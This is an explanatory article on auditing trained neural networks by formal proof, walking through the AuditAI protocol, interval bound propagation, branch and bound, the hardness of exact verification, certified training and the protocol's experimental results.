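# Auditing a trained model by formal proof, with the auditor separate from the designer

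## Designer, auditor, specification and proof

Auditing by formal proof is a way of checking a trained machine-learning model before anyone relies on it. One party, the designer, trains the model and submits it. An independent party, the auditor, has a specification, which is a precise written statement of what the model must do, and tries to compute a mathematical proof that the model does it for every input the specification covers. A model that passes can be used within those limits, and one that fails goes back to the designer. *Auditing AI Models for Verified Deployment under Semantic Specifications* (Bharadhwaj, Huang and colleagues, 2021) describes this arrangement and calls its version AuditAI. The proof techniques come from formal verification, a branch of computer science that developed around conventional software and circuits and was applied to neural networks only later. *Branch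 and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2019) traces the first method for neural networks to 2001, for networks with a single hidden layer, and dates work on non-trivial models to 2017.

### The two roles

Suppose a hospital wants to buy a classifier that flags pneumonia on chest X-rays. The company that trained it reports high accuracy on a set of test images. The hospital cannot check this claim itself, so it asks an outside body to check it. The company is the designer and the outside body is the auditor.

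One reason to separate the auditor from the designer is that the company earns money when the model passes. Another applies even to a scrupulous company. Its engineers chose the test images, quite possibly from the same scanners that supplied the training images, and each time they adjust the model after looking at the test results, the test set becomes a little more like training data. They also decided what counts as a failure, a decision they no longer control when an auditor sets the requirements independently. Bharadhwaj and colleagues argue that a thorough audit requires a clear separation between development and testing. In their scheme, the auditor lists the specifications, receives the finished model, and either returns it or releases it with a spec sheet that tells users the input ranges for which the model passed.

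### Networks and specifications

A neural network is a function built in layers. The X-ray enters as a list of numbers, one per pixel. Each layer multiplies its input by a table of weights W, adds a list of constants b (the biases), and applies a function called the activation to each number. The most common activation is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero, so ReLU(t) = max(0, t). The last layer, which usually has no activation, produces one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the model's answer. Once training ends, the weights and biases are fixed, so the network is an ordinary mathematical function and questions about it have definite answers, though these may be hard to find.

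A specification has two parts: a set of inputs, and a condition that the outputs must meet on all of them. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, use a form that covers many useful cases. Writing z for the list of output scores, they require

c · z + d ≤ 0 for every input in the set,

where c is a list of coefficients and d a constant. For the hospital, take an X-ray that radiologists agree shows pneumonia. Giving the "healthy" score the coefficient +1, the "pneumonia" score −1, and setting d to zero turns the condition into "healthy minus pneumonia is never positive", which means that the model never prefers the wrong answer. With more than two classes the auditor checks one such inequality per wrong class.

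The most studied choice for the set of inputs is every input within a stated distance of a given one. A model is locally robust at that input if its answer stays the same across the set. For images, distance usually means the largest change to any single pixel, so the set contains every image in which no pixel differs from the original by more than some ε. Gowal and colleagues also require the answer to match the true label, so an image the model already misclassifies fails immediately.

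Some specifications concern how a network must behave in a particular situation, rather than how it responds to small disturbances. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) studied prototype networks for a collision-avoidance system in unmanned aircraft. They proved, among other properties, that the network always reports "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away.

Local robustness concerns only the neighbourhood of one image. This limit matters to the hospital because the next patient's X-ray will almost certainly lie outside the neighbourhood of every image the auditor examined. An auditor can try to prove the property for each of a thousand labelled images and report the share for which no proof was found, which the field calls the verified error. Although each successful proof is a theorem, the verified error is a sample statistic, and it applies to future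 patients only as far as the sample resembles them.

### Why a passed test is not a proof

The set of inputs in a robustness specification is enormous even when ε is tiny. If each pixel in a 100 by 100 image can stay as it is or move one grey level up or down, there are 3 to the power of 10,000 possible images. That number has more than 4,700 digits, so any test set can cover only a negligible fraction of the images.

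A more directed test is projected gradient descent, a standard attack that starts from a random point in the permitted range and repeatedly adjusts the pixels in whichever direction most increases the model's error. This attack can miss errors. Gowal and colleagues used it on a small network's classification of a handwritten "eight", with 200 steps from each of ten random starts, and the network still classified the worst image they found as an "eight". An exhaustive search of the same range found an image that the network classified as a "two". Bunel and colleagues cite Edsger Dijkstra's remark that "testing shows the presence, not the absence of bugs", and they require a proof to establish that no counterexample can exist.

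A program that attempts such proofs is a verifier. *Automated machine learning for neural network verification* (König, 2025) gives the two standard measures of a verifier's quality, soundness and completeness. A verifier is sound if it reports that a property holds only when it does. It is complete if, given enough time and memory, it settles every case one way or the other. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always reports "undecided" is sound. An attack search can prove that a property fails by finding a counterexample, but finding none is only weak evidence that the property holds. An audit requires a sound verifier, because an unsound one could pass a dangerous model. Incompleteness has a different drawback, which the next method shows.

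### Interval bound propagation

The simplest useful verifier replaces each number in the network by a range that must contain it, and pushes the ranges through the layers one at a time. This is interval bound propagation, the plainest member of a family of methods that go by the name of bound propagation. Gowal and colleagues describe each range by its centre (the midpoint) and its radius (half the width). At the input the centre is the original image and the radius is ε for every pixel. A layer with weights W and biases b then updates them as follows:

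new centre = W × old centre + b

new radius = |W| × old radius

where |W| is the table W with all minus signs removed. The first rule is what the layer does to any list of numbers. The second follows from asking how far a weighted sum can stray from its central value. Each input can deviate by at most its own radius, and the sum strays furthest upward when inputs with positive weights sit at the top of their ranges and inputs with negative weights at the bottom. Every term then contributes the size of its weight times its radius, and the signs drop out. The furthest downward excursion is the mirror image.

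The verifier then converts the centre and radius back into the two ends of the range, centre minus radius and centre plus radius, and applies the activation to each. The two ends are enough for ReLU because it never decreases as its input grows, so the lowest input gives the lowest output and the highest input gives the highest. They are also enough for any other monotone activation. The verifier repeats these steps through the last layer, then compares the lowest possible score for the right class with the highest possible score for each wrong class. If the right class's lowest score is above all of the others, the specification holds. The whole calculation takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

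A network small enough to work through by hand shows where the method falls short. It has one input x between 0 and 1, two hidden neurons h1 = ReLU(x) and h2 = ReLU(x), and the output y = h1 − h2. The specification requires y to be at most 0.5. The two neurons are identical, so y is always 0, which satisfies the specification by a margin of 0.5.

The input has centre 0.5 and radius 0.5. Both hidden neurons have weight 1 and no bias, so they have the same centre and radius. Their range is [0, 1], which ReLU leaves unchanged. The output has weights 1 and −1, so its centre is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. Its radius is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, because the radius is computed with the absolute weights |W|. The verifier therefore bounds y within [−1, 1].

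That conclusion is correct because 0 lies in the range, but it is useless because the range extends beyond 0.5. Such bounds are called sound but incomplete. Each range is as tight as it can be for a single neuron, but the calculation lets h1 and h2 vary independently even though both are copies of x. It therefore includes y = 1, which would require h1 = 1 and h2 = 0 at the same time, and no value of x produces that.

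Bharadhwaj and colleagues acknowledge that a verifier of this kind will report some specifications as unmet when the model meets them, and they describe this as erring on the side of caution. In an audit, the designer bears the consequences of these errors. A hospital may find them acceptable, but a company whose model fails despite meeting the specification will want a more accurate result, and it can either change the network or ask for more computation.

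Training a network to be easier to verify works surprisingly well. Gowal and colleagues added the interval bounds to the training objective, which rewarded tight bounds as well as correct answers. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with ε = 0.1 on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1, this reduced the verified error to 2.23%, from 3.67% for the best earlier method. Training against a sound verifier is much less of a concern than training on a test set, because a proof about the final weights holds however the designer arrived at them. The designer's advance knowledge of the verifier still affects how easy the proof is. Gowal and colleagues note that networks trained against one verification procedure can often be verified only by that procedure.

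### Branch and bound

The other remedy is to cut the problem into pieces. Splitting the range of x at 0.5 and running the same calculation on each half gives this:

| Range of x | Range of h1 and of h2 | Bounds on y | Is y at most 0.5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0, 1] | [0, 1] | [−1, 1] | undecided |
| [0, 0.5] | [0, 0.5] | [−0.5, 0.5] | proved |
| [0.5, 1] | [0.5, 1] | [−0.5, 0.5] | proved |

Every x lies in one half or the other, so the two partial proofs together prove the specification.

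The general procedure is branch and bound. The verifier keeps a list of pieces of the input set, starting with the whole set. It repeatedly takes a piece off the list, splits it, and computes bounds on each part. It discards the parts whose bounds guarantee the specification and returns the others to the list. It also tries concrete inputs, and stops with a counterexample if one violates the specification. If the list becomes empty, the specification holds on the whole input set. Bunel and colleagues show that several earlier verifiers, including Reluplex, are special cases of this scheme, with different rules for choosing what to split and how to bound it.

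Splitting the input can require too many pieces when the bound to be proved is tight or the input has many dimensions. In the small network, a piece of width w always yields bounds of [−w, w], so proving y ≤ 0.1 would take ten pieces, and proving y ≤ 0, which is also true, would take infinitely many. For an image with 10,000 pixels, halving the range of each pixel just once creates 2^10,000 boxes.

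Many verifiers therefore split on the neurons. A ReLU has two modes: it passes its input through when the input is positive and returns zero when it is negative. *Fast and Complete* (2020) describes the step as dividing the problem at one ReLU into those two cases and computing a sound bound for each. Once the mode of every ReLU is fixed, the problem is linear, and linear programming, a standard and efficient technique, finds the exact extreme value of the output. In the example, x is never negative, so both neurons are always in the first mode and y = x − x = 0, which satisfies the borderline specification y ≤ 0.

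Bunel and colleagues use a slightly richer example. Two inputs, x1 and x2, range over [−2, 2], the hidden neurons are a = ReLU(x1 + x2) and b = ReLU(−x1 − x2), and the output is y = −a − b. The task is to prove that y stays above −5. Interval bounds place a and b in [0, 4], which only guarantees that y is at least −8. Splitting on the sign of x1 + x2, the input to a, gives a tighter bound. If x1 + x2 is positive or zero, b is 0 and a is at most 4, so y is at least −4. If x1 + x2 is negative, a is 0 and b is at most 4, so y is again at least −4. These two cases complete the proof, provided the verifier applies the condition on x1 + x2 when it bounds b.

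### How hard exact verification is

Each ReLU has two cases, so n of them can require 2ⁿ cases. The aircraft networks that Katz and colleagues studied had 300 ReLUs each, for a worst case of about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Reluplex proved several properties of these networks with far fewer cases, because many of the neurons did not matter for a given property. But a better algorithm is unlikely to remove the exponential worst case. Katz and colleagues argued that the problem is NP-complete, which puts it in a large family of problems for which nobody has found a method that is fast on every instance. A fast method for any one of these problems would give a fast method for all of them.

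Their proof had gaps, which Sälzer and Lange (2022) repaired in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*. The repaired construction shows where the hardness comes from. It starts from 3SAT, a logic puzzle with a set of true-or-false variables and a list of clauses. Each clause names three variables, some perhaps negated, and at least one of the three must come out true. Write true as 1 and false as 0. The expression 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2 − x3) then equals 1 if any of the three inputs is 1, and 0 if none is. A negated variable is written as 1 − x. Adding up the results for m clauses gives m exactly when all the clauses hold. But a network accepts any real number as input, not only 0 and 1, and the part of the 2017 construction that was meant to exclude intermediate values let all of them through. Sälzer and Lange replaced it with ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½, which is zero only at x = 0 and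 x = 1. The puzzle has a solution exactly when some input gives the total m and keeps all these terms at zero. A verifier that was fast on every network could therefore solve every such puzzle quickly. This result already holds for networks with one hidden layer and a single output.

These networks need one input per variable, but narrower networks are mostly no easier to check. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) considers networks with a single input between 0 and 1, as in the worked example, and many layers of only four neurons each. It encodes an entire assignment of true and false in the digits of that input and shows that finding a violating input is still NP-complete. The problem is easy with one neuron per layer, and its difficulty with two or three is still unknown.

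They also show that the auditor's question, whether every input satisfies the specification, is coNP-complete in the same setting, which means that deciding whether some input violates it is NP-complete. Anyone can confirm a counterexample by running the network on it once, but a proof that no counterexample exists may consist of an enormous number of cases. To check such a proof, a third party must either repeat the search or have a certificate, which is a record of the proof that a simpler program can check.

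The worked example was easy because it was shallow and one-dimensional. A ReLU network divides its input space into regions on each of which it is linear. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) relates the difficulty of verification to the number of these regions. With n neurons per hidden layer, ℓ layers and d inputs, there can be on the order of n^((ℓ−1)d) regions. Under the common assumption that 3SAT takes exponential time, going through all of them is essentially the best possible general method. The exponent is 1 for the worked example and 10,000 for a two-layer network reading a 10,000-pixel X-ray.

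These are worst cases, and the networks in the proofs look nothing like trained classifiers. Real classifiers can be easier to verify, within limits. König tested a range of complete verifiers on 2,500 local-robustness questions about ReLU networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. Three verifiers that run on graphics processors together settled 2,364 of the questions, while five that run on ordinary processors settled 972. A complete verifier that runs out of time leaves the auditor in the same position as an incomplete one. Gowal and colleagues tested their own networks with an exact solver, allowing it ten minutes per image. If time ran out, they used a looser calculation, and if that failed too, they counted the image as an error. An audit could adopt the same rule, which would keep its results sound but fail some good models.

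### What the auditor needs to see

Every step above uses W and b, so the auditor needs white-box access, meaning access to the weights themselves. Black-box access, in which the auditor submits inputs and reads the outputs, is enough to find counterexamples, but it cannot support a proof unless there are few enough possible inputs to try them all.

The small network shows why the auditor needs the weights. Suppose the auditor may only choose values of x and observe y. Any finite set of queries leaves a gap between two neighbouring values, say from p to p + 2δ. A designer could add three hidden neurons, ReLU(x − p), ReLU(x − p − δ) and ReLU(x − p − 2δ), with output weights 1/δ, −2/δ and 1/δ. Together they form a spike that reaches 1 in the middle of the gap and is zero outside it. All the auditor's queries still return 0, but the specification is now false. Training can also produce such a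 spike without anyone planting it, as happened with the "eight" that became a "two". A guaranteed limit on how steeply the output can change would exclude narrow spikes, but the auditor would have to derive that limit from the weights too, and Froese and colleagues show that computing it exactly is NP-hard.

Bharadhwaj and colleagues use "black-box verification" for an audit in which development and testing are strictly separate, and "white-box" for one in which the auditor also knows the model's internal design and the designer trains with the specifications in view. Even in their black-box case, the auditor propagates bounds through the model, which requires its weights. A proof-based audit can therefore be independent of the designer, but it can't rely only on the model's inputs and outputs. The X-ray company must either give the auditor the weights, which are probably its most valuable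 asset, or find a way to run the computation without showing them to the auditor.

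## The AuditAI protocol and its theorem

Bharadhwaj and colleagues developed AuditAI at the chip maker Nvidia and presented it at a 2021 workshop on socially responsible machine learning. They took the idea from failure-mode and effects analysis, in which engineers list the ways a system could fail before putting it into service. In AuditAI, the designer gives the auditor the trained model, including its weights.

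### The sequence of an audit

1. The auditor writes down the specifications for the intended use. Bharadhwaj and colleagues call each one a unit test, after the small checks that programmers run on single pieces of code.
2. The designer trains a model and submits it.
3. The auditor tries to prove every specification on the list.
4. If any proof fails, the auditor returns the model, and the designer changes it and submits it again.
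5. If every proof succeeds, the auditor releases the model with a spec sheet of the verified ranges.

In a post on Nvidia's developer site, Bharadhwaj and colleagues add a third party, the end user, whose needs the audit must meet. In the X-ray example, the end user is the hospital, which runs each new image through an encoder, compares the result with the spec sheet, and decides whether to rely on the model for that image.

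The scheme sets no limit on resubmissions. This is harmless for a single proof, but the unit tests in the paper often require a minimum accuracy, such as over 95% when the face is turned by less than some angle. An auditor can only check this on a sample of images, by counting those for which a proof succeeds. As with any test set, the auditor would need new images for each round of resubmission.

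### The unit test as a formula

Bharadhwaj and colleagues write a unit test as

F(x, y) ≤ 0 for every x with e_i(x) in S_i, where y = f(x).

Here x is an input, f is the model, y is its output and i numbers the tests. The function e_i extracts the feature that test i is about, S_i is the range of that feature the test covers, and F is a formula whose value is zero or below when the output is acceptable. Unlike the robustness specifications in the previous section, this one includes e_i, which lets the auditor describe the inputs by a property people care about rather than by how far each pixel may move.

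Their example is a classifier that decides whether a person in a photograph wears glasses. A score of zero or below means glasses, and a positive score means no glasses. The function e_i measures the angle of the face, and S_i contains all angles of less than 30° to either side. The condition on the output is

F = −f(x) · f(x₀) ≤ 0,

where x₀ is the same face seen from the front. If the two scores have the same sign, their product is positive and F is negative, so the test holds. If turning the head moves the score across zero, the signs differ, F is positive and the test fails.

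This condition only requires consistency, so a model that misses the glasses in the frontal photograph can satisfy it by missing them at every other angle too. In their proofs, Bharadhwaj and colleagues use the stricter requirement that the answer match the true label, in the linear form c · z + d ≤ 0 from the previous section.

### From pixels to latent codes

Turning a face by 5° barely changes it for a human viewer, but it changes many pixels by a large amount. A pixel-by-pixel specification wide enough to include the turned face would also include images that show no face, so no useful classifier could satisfy it.

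Bharadhwaj and colleagues first consider a way around this that doesn't change the designer's model. Suppose the auditor has a generator, a program that takes a frontal photograph and an angle and produces the same face at that angle. The auditor picks a small range of angles, computes pixel bounds that contain every image the generator can produce at those angles, and propagates the bounds through the model. If the specification holds, the auditor tries a wider range of angles, and continues until the proof fails. The widest range that passed becomes S_i.

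They think that a generator this reliable is an unrealistic assumption and that the pixel ranges would be far too wide. Suppose a single white dot moves along a row of ten pixels as the angle changes, so that exactly one pixel is white at every angle. Ranges that contain all ten images must let each pixel vary independently from black to white, so they also admit an all-white row, an all-black row and every pattern in between. The model would have to answer correctly on all of these. The auditor might then be able to prove the specification only for rotations of up to 1°, which would be of little use.

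AuditAI verifies the classifier over latent codes instead of images. A latent code is a fairly short list of numbers that stands for an image, and a generative model is a network trained to produce realistic images from such codes. In a well-organised code, single numbers or small groups of them correspond to recognisable features such as pose or brightness. The classifier and the generative model share an encoder e, which turns the image x into a latent code z. A smaller network, the classifier head f_d, turns z into scores, so the full classifier is f(x) = f_d(e(x)). The auditor can then express "turn the head a little" as a small range for one number in z and propagate that range through f_d alone.

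In the experiments, f_d has just five fully connected layers with ReLU activations, so the calculation avoids both the large image-processing part of the model and the expansion back into pixels. The proof also no longer requires a perfect generator, because it doesn't use the generated images. But it starts at the latent code, so it cannot show that the encoder gives a real photograph the right code.

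### Theorem 1 and its proof

The paper's Theorem 1 concerns one input x, with latent code z₀ = e(x), and the set of all codes whose i-th entry, or group of entries, lies within ε of the corresponding part of z₀. According to the theorem, the auditor is "guaranteed to be able to generate a proof" for verifying whether c · f_d(z) + d ≤ 0 for every z in this set.

This set is much smaller than the one in the unit-test formula, which covers every face turned by less than 30°, regardless of person or lighting. The theorem covers only codes around a single z₀, and its proof keeps all the other entries of the code fixed, so it applies to one face turned by up to a certain angle with everything else unchanged.

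The proof first restates the problem as a search for the worst case, which is the largest value of c · f_d(z) + d on the set. The specification holds if this value is zero or less. Finding the value exactly is NP-hard in general, so the auditor computes an upper bound instead.

The first layer needs its own rule, because ε may limit the change in the code in different ways. It may limit the largest change to any entry (written p = ∞) or the ordinary straight-line distance (p = 2), among others. A neuron with weights w and bias b computes w · z + b, and changing the code by δ changes this by w · δ. Hölder's inequality gives

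|w · δ| ≤ ‖w‖_q ‖δ‖_p whenever 1/p + 1/q = 1,

where ‖·‖_p is the measure of length that belongs to p. The neuron's value before the activation therefore lies within ε‖w‖_q of w · z₀ + b. For weights 3 and 4 and ε = 0.1, the radius is 0.1 × (3 + 4) = 0.7 if each entry may change by up to ε, and 0.1 × √(3² + 4²) = 0.5 if the straight-line distance is at most ε. If a test moves only one entry, only that entry's weight counts, and every choice of p gives the same radius.

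From there on the proof is ordinary interval bound propagation, written for the two ends of each range instead of its centre and radius. With h for the activation, the rule for the upper end is

new upper end = h(W × (upper + lower)/2 + b + |W| × (upper − lower)/2)

and the lower end follows the same rule with a minus sign before |W|.

At the output, the auditor uses the upper bound of each score whose coefficient in c is positive and the lower bound of each score whose coefficient is negative. The auditor then adds d to the weighted sum of these bounds and compares the total with zero.

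The appendix to Bharadhwaj and colleagues' paper misprints these rules. In both the PDF and web versions, the centre term of the upper rule is (upper − lower)/2 when it should be (upper + lower)/2. A range of [4, 6] that passes through a neuron with weight 1 and no bias should stay [4, 6], but an implementation of the printed rule would put its upper end at 1 + 1 = 2, below the lower end. The first-layer upper bound also has −ε where it needs +ε. The appendix also treats part of the first layer's output as fixed when only some entries of the code change, although in a fully connected layer every neuron's output normally depends on the entries that change. Applying Hölder's inequality to the weights on those entries and keeping every neuron's range corrects this.

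A program that implements the formulas as printed could pass a model that violates its specification, but the method itself is sound. Gowal and colleagues give the correct recursion, as does *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2019). The AuditAI experiments used an existing software library, so the misprints probably did not affect their results.

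### What the theorem establishes

A small classifier head shows how far the corrected proof reaches. Let the latent code of an X-ray with pneumonia be (1, 2), and suppose the first entry tracks brightness. The head computes

pneumonia score = ReLU(z₁ + z₂)

healthy score = ReLU(z₁) + 1.

The auditor wants to prove that "healthy minus pneumonia" is at most zero when z₁ moves by up to ε and z₂ stays at 2.

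| ε | Highest healthy score | Lowest pneumonia score | Upper bound on the difference | True maximum | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.4 | 2.6 | −0.2 | −1 | proved |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | −1 | not proved, though true |
| 2.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 4 | 0.5 | not proved, and false |

The auditor sees positive bounds for both ε = 1 and ε = 2.5. The model meets the specification in only one of these cases, but the auditor cannot tell this from the calculation.

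The argument establishes that the specification holds whenever the bound is zero or less, which is soundness but not completeness. The theorem's wording suggests more, because a proof of "whether" a specification holds sounds like an answer in every case. In their Nvidia post, Bharadhwaj and colleagues likewise promise "a proof of whether the verification is true or false". To prove "false", the auditor would need a counterexample, which bound propagation does not produce. The appendix's remark about erring on the side of caution corrects this, but neither the theorem nor the post includes it.

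Xu, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond*, describe the library that AuditAI uses, and they word their claims more carefully. In Theorem 1, they claim only that the computed bounds are valid, and they note that exact bounds are usually intractable.

A designer who gets the model back does not learn whether it is faulty or merely hard to verify. An auditor should at least record the result as "not proved" rather than "violated". Often the auditor could do more. When a test moves a single entry of the code, branch and bound only has to split one range. In the example with ε = 1, z₁ runs from 0 to 2. Cutting this range in half gives two pieces of radius 0.5, and the bound on each is exactly 0, which completes the proof. With ε = 2.5, testing the lowest value, z₁ = −1.5, produces a counterexample. Bournez and colleagues showed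 that even networks with one input can be hard to verify in the worst case, but trying takes little computation.

### A tighter bound

The experiments use CROWN-IBP rather than plain interval bounds. Zhang and colleagues introduced this method to make training more stable, because interval bounds are very loose when training starts.

Interval bounds fail on the small head because they don't account for both scores depending on z₁. CROWN, the tighter of the method's two parts, bounds each score between two linear functions of the input instead of two constants. For ε = 1, neither ReLU has a negative input, so the healthy score is exactly z₁ + 1 and the pneumonia score is exactly z₁ + 2. Subtracting the second from the first cancels z₁ and gives the true difference, −1.

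If a ReLU's input can be either negative or positive, no single line matches the ReLU, so the verifier bounds it with one line above and another below. For an input between −1 and 1, the line (t + 1)/2 is a valid upper bound, since it meets the ReLU at both ends and lies above it in between. These lines depend on each neuron's range, which CROWN-IBP gets from a quick interval pass forwards through the network. It then works backwards from the scores, replacing each neuron by its lines until the bounds depend only on the input. On the small head, this proves the specification for every ε up to 2, the largest value for which it is true, while plain intervals prove it only up to 0.5.

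Xu and colleagues automated the derivation in a library that handles networks of almost any structure, much as standard software computes gradients automatically. The AuditAI paper's appendix proves the theorem for fully connected heads and refers readers to this library for other kinds of head. The tighter bound is still sound but incomplete, so the theorem's limits stay the same.

### Training for the audit

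Bharadhwaj and colleagues ask for a clear separation between development and testing. They then relax it by letting the designer know the auditor's tests and train the model to pass them.

The practical case for this is strong. Gowal and colleagues compared networks for handwritten digits, allowing pixel changes of up to 0.1. They trained one network on the worst images an attack could find. It misclassified 0.59% of the ordinary test images and 1.34% under attack, but their solver could not verify it beyond trivial bounds in the time allowed. The network they trained with interval bounds had higher error rates, 1.06% and 2.11%, but it has a verified error of 2.23%. An auditor who accepts only proofs would reject the network that looks better and accept the other. Under strict separation, a company could submit an excellent X-ray model and have almost no chance of passing.

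Dvijotham, Gowal and colleagues (2018) make a related point in *Training Verified Learners with Learned Verifiers*, which is that a failed verification doesn't show how to change the network. They therefore trained the model and its verifier together. One network, the predictor, classifies the inputs. A second network chooses numbers, called multipliers, that turn the search for the worst case into an easier problem. Instead of requiring each layer's values to follow exactly from the layer before, the verifier adds the size of any mismatch, weighted by the multipliers, to the objective. The genuine values have no mismatch, so the genuine worst case is still among the candidates, and the maximum over this larger set cannot be lower than it. Any choice of multipliers therefore gives a valid upper bound, so a poor choice by the second network makes the bound looser but doesn't make the verifier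 unsound.

At every training step, both networks adjust to reduce a weighted sum of the classification error and the bound on the violation. Earlier methods had solved an optimisation problem for each training example, which was slow. Gowal and colleagues later replaced the second network with interval bounds, and Zhang and colleagues with CROWN-IBP. Training of this kind, in which the verifier's bound is part of the objective, goes by the name of certified training. AuditAI applies it to latent codes, with the objective

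L = L_task + γ L_spec + δ L_gen,

where γ and δ set the weights of the second and third terms.

L_task is cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, which is small when the model gives the true class a much higher score than the others. If the model gives an X-ray with pneumonia a score of 3 for "pneumonia" and 1 for "healthy", the loss is ln(1 + e^(1−3)), or about 0.13.

L_spec is the same loss computed on the worst scores the bounds allow, which are the lowest for the true class and the highest for every other class. Suppose the bounds leave "pneumonia" anywhere from 1.5 to 4.5 and "healthy" from −0.5 to 2.5. The worst scores are then 1.5 and 2.5, and the loss rises to ln(1 + e), or about 1.31. Zhang and colleagues explain that L_spec is an upper bound on the loss for every input in the set, so lowering it limits the worst case. Training on attacks reduces only a lower bound on the worst-case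 loss, so it gives no such guarantee.

L_gen, the generative model's loss, keeps the latent codes tied to recognisable features. Without it, the auditor could not interpret a range in the code. In the experiments, Bharadhwaj and colleagues first took an existing generative model or trained one. They then trained the head for 100 passes through the data, using ordinary training for the first five. This took seven or eight hours on a single graphics processor.

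Certified training also removes much of the problem with the theorem. On digits with a maximum change of ε = 0.3, Gowal and colleagues measured a verified error of 8.21% with interval bounds and 8.05% with their near-exact solver, so the fast interval verifier wrongly rejected very few images. The gap was wider on small colour photographs with ε = 2/255, at 55.88% and 49.98%.

A certified model can be less accurate than an ordinary one. On images from ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, an ordinarily trained network misclassified 48.84% of the unmodified images and the certified one misclassified 84.04%. A hospital might reasonably prefer a more accurate model without a proof.

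### The cost to independence

An auditor can usually protect a test by keeping it secret, but this works poorly for proofs because a model that has not been trained for a specification will probably fail it whether or not it behaves well. The designer therefore has to know which specifications will be checked, and will concentrate on those. The proofs remain valid, but passing every specification is no longer much evidence about behaviour the auditor forgot to include.

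The designer also has to know which verifier the auditor will run. Zhang and colleagues trained a digit classifier with interval bounds at ε = 0.3 and verified it in three ways. Interval bounds gave a verified error of 10.68%, CROWN, which is typically much tighter, gave 65.26%, and another linear method gave 97.77%. All three are sound, so the lowest figure is a valid guarantee, but an auditor who had independently picked one of the other two methods would have failed the model. A sensible auditor would run several sound verifiers and accept a proof from any of them, which leaves the choice of training method to the designer.

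A more serious difficulty is that the designer may control the encoder, and with it the meaning of the specification. Bharadhwaj and colleagues want the latent space to make the verified range as large as possible, and a designer can enlarge the range just by changing the units. If the encoder multiplies the brightness entry by ten and the head divides it by ten again, the model gives the same answers as before, but a range of ε now covers a tenth of the change in brightness. The small head above, which passed with interval bounds up to ε = 0.5, would pass up to ε = 5 without being any more robust. This is harder to do when the encoder comes from a generative model that was finished beforehand, as in the experiments. The protocol has no rule against it, however, so an auditor should supply the encoder or measure its scale on images whose brightness or pose the auditor already knows.

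## What AuditAI's experiments show and what its guarantee covers

Bharadhwaj and colleagues tested AuditAI in 2021 on photographs from ImageNet, chest X-rays from the CheXpert collection, portraits from Flickr, and photographs of towers. They measured verified error on images held out from the classifier head's training, and repeated the training with four random seeds.

### Verified error on four collections

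On ImageNet, Bharadhwaj and colleagues used 100 of the 1,000 classes and treated each class as a unit test, in which every code within ε of an image's own code must receive the right class. For the X-rays, they trained separate classifiers for pneumonia, edema (fluid in the lungs) and fractures. The portrait classifier decides whether a person wears glasses as the pose or expression varies. The tower classifier decides whether there is green vegetation as the clouds or brightness vary. The columns below give ε as a share of what they call its nominal value, which is 0.02 on ImageNet and 2.0 elsewhere.

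| Unit test | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, average over 100 classes | 0.20 | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.89 |
| X-rays, pneumonia | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.43 |
| X-rays, edema | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.41 |
| X-rays, fracture | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.42 |
| Glasses, pose varies | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.48 |
| Glasses, expression varies | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.58 |
| Vegetation, clouds vary | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.32 | 0.44 |
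| Vegetation, brightness varies | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.35 | 0.49 |

The average verified error on ImageNet rises from 0.20 at ε = 0.005 to 0.89 at ε = 0.02, where the proof fails for nearly nine images in ten. The error also varies widely between classes. At ε = 0.005 it is 0.07 for the easiest class and 0.41 for the hardest, so a user who cares about one kind of object needs the figure for that class.

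The pneumonia figures look much better, but the classifier has only two answers to choose from. One that ignores the X-ray and always gives the more common answer is perfectly robust, and its verified error is at most 0.5 for any ε. The pneumonia classifier is no better than this at ε = 4, where its verified error is 0.51. The portrait and tower classifiers also have verified errors above 0.5 at ε = 3. For smaller ε, the comparison depends on the share of test X-rays that show pneumonia, which the paper does not give. If 12% did, always answering "healthy" would match the pneumonia classifier's verified error at ε = 1.

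AuditAI's main experiments used a newly trained head for each ε. A supplementary experiment is closer to an audit, because an auditor receives one finished model. It used portrait and tower heads trained once, at ε = 1, and verified at every other value. The results barely changed. With varying pose, for example, the verified error was 0.39 instead of 0.37 at ε = 1.5, and 0.51 instead of 0.48 at ε = 2.

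A user couldn't work out from any of these figures how far a face may turn. Bharadhwaj and colleagues introduce unit tests with angles in degrees, but report the results in units of the latent code and don't convert them. The rows for the X-ray tests differ in the condition that the classifier is meant to detect, and the tests don't vary any named feature. The training and test data also partly overlap, because the generative model for the X-rays was trained on all of CheXpert, including the images later used to test the heads.

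### The comparison with pixel ranges

Bharadhwaj and colleagues also tested whether latent ranges cover more than pixel ranges. They trained a second ImageNet classifier on pixel ranges with the same method, CROWN-IBP, and compared the two classifiers at settings where their verified errors were equal. To put the ranges on a common scale, they propagated the pixel range to the layer that holds the latent code and divided each range by a typical value of the code. At a verified error of 0.88, AuditAI's range was 20% of the typical value and the pixel-based range was 0.21%. At a verified error of 0.50, the figures were 12% and 0.14%.

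AuditAI's ranges are therefore some 90 times wider when measured in the latent code. But the two classifiers have different codes, and dividing by a typical value doesn't make them fully comparable. If an encoder added 10 to every entry and the head subtracted it again, the percentage would shrink but every answer would stay the same. The team's other comparison avoids this problem by using the generative model to translate the latent ranges back into pixels. Measured this way, AuditAI's variations were 20% larger at a verified error of 0.88 and 17% larger at 0.50.

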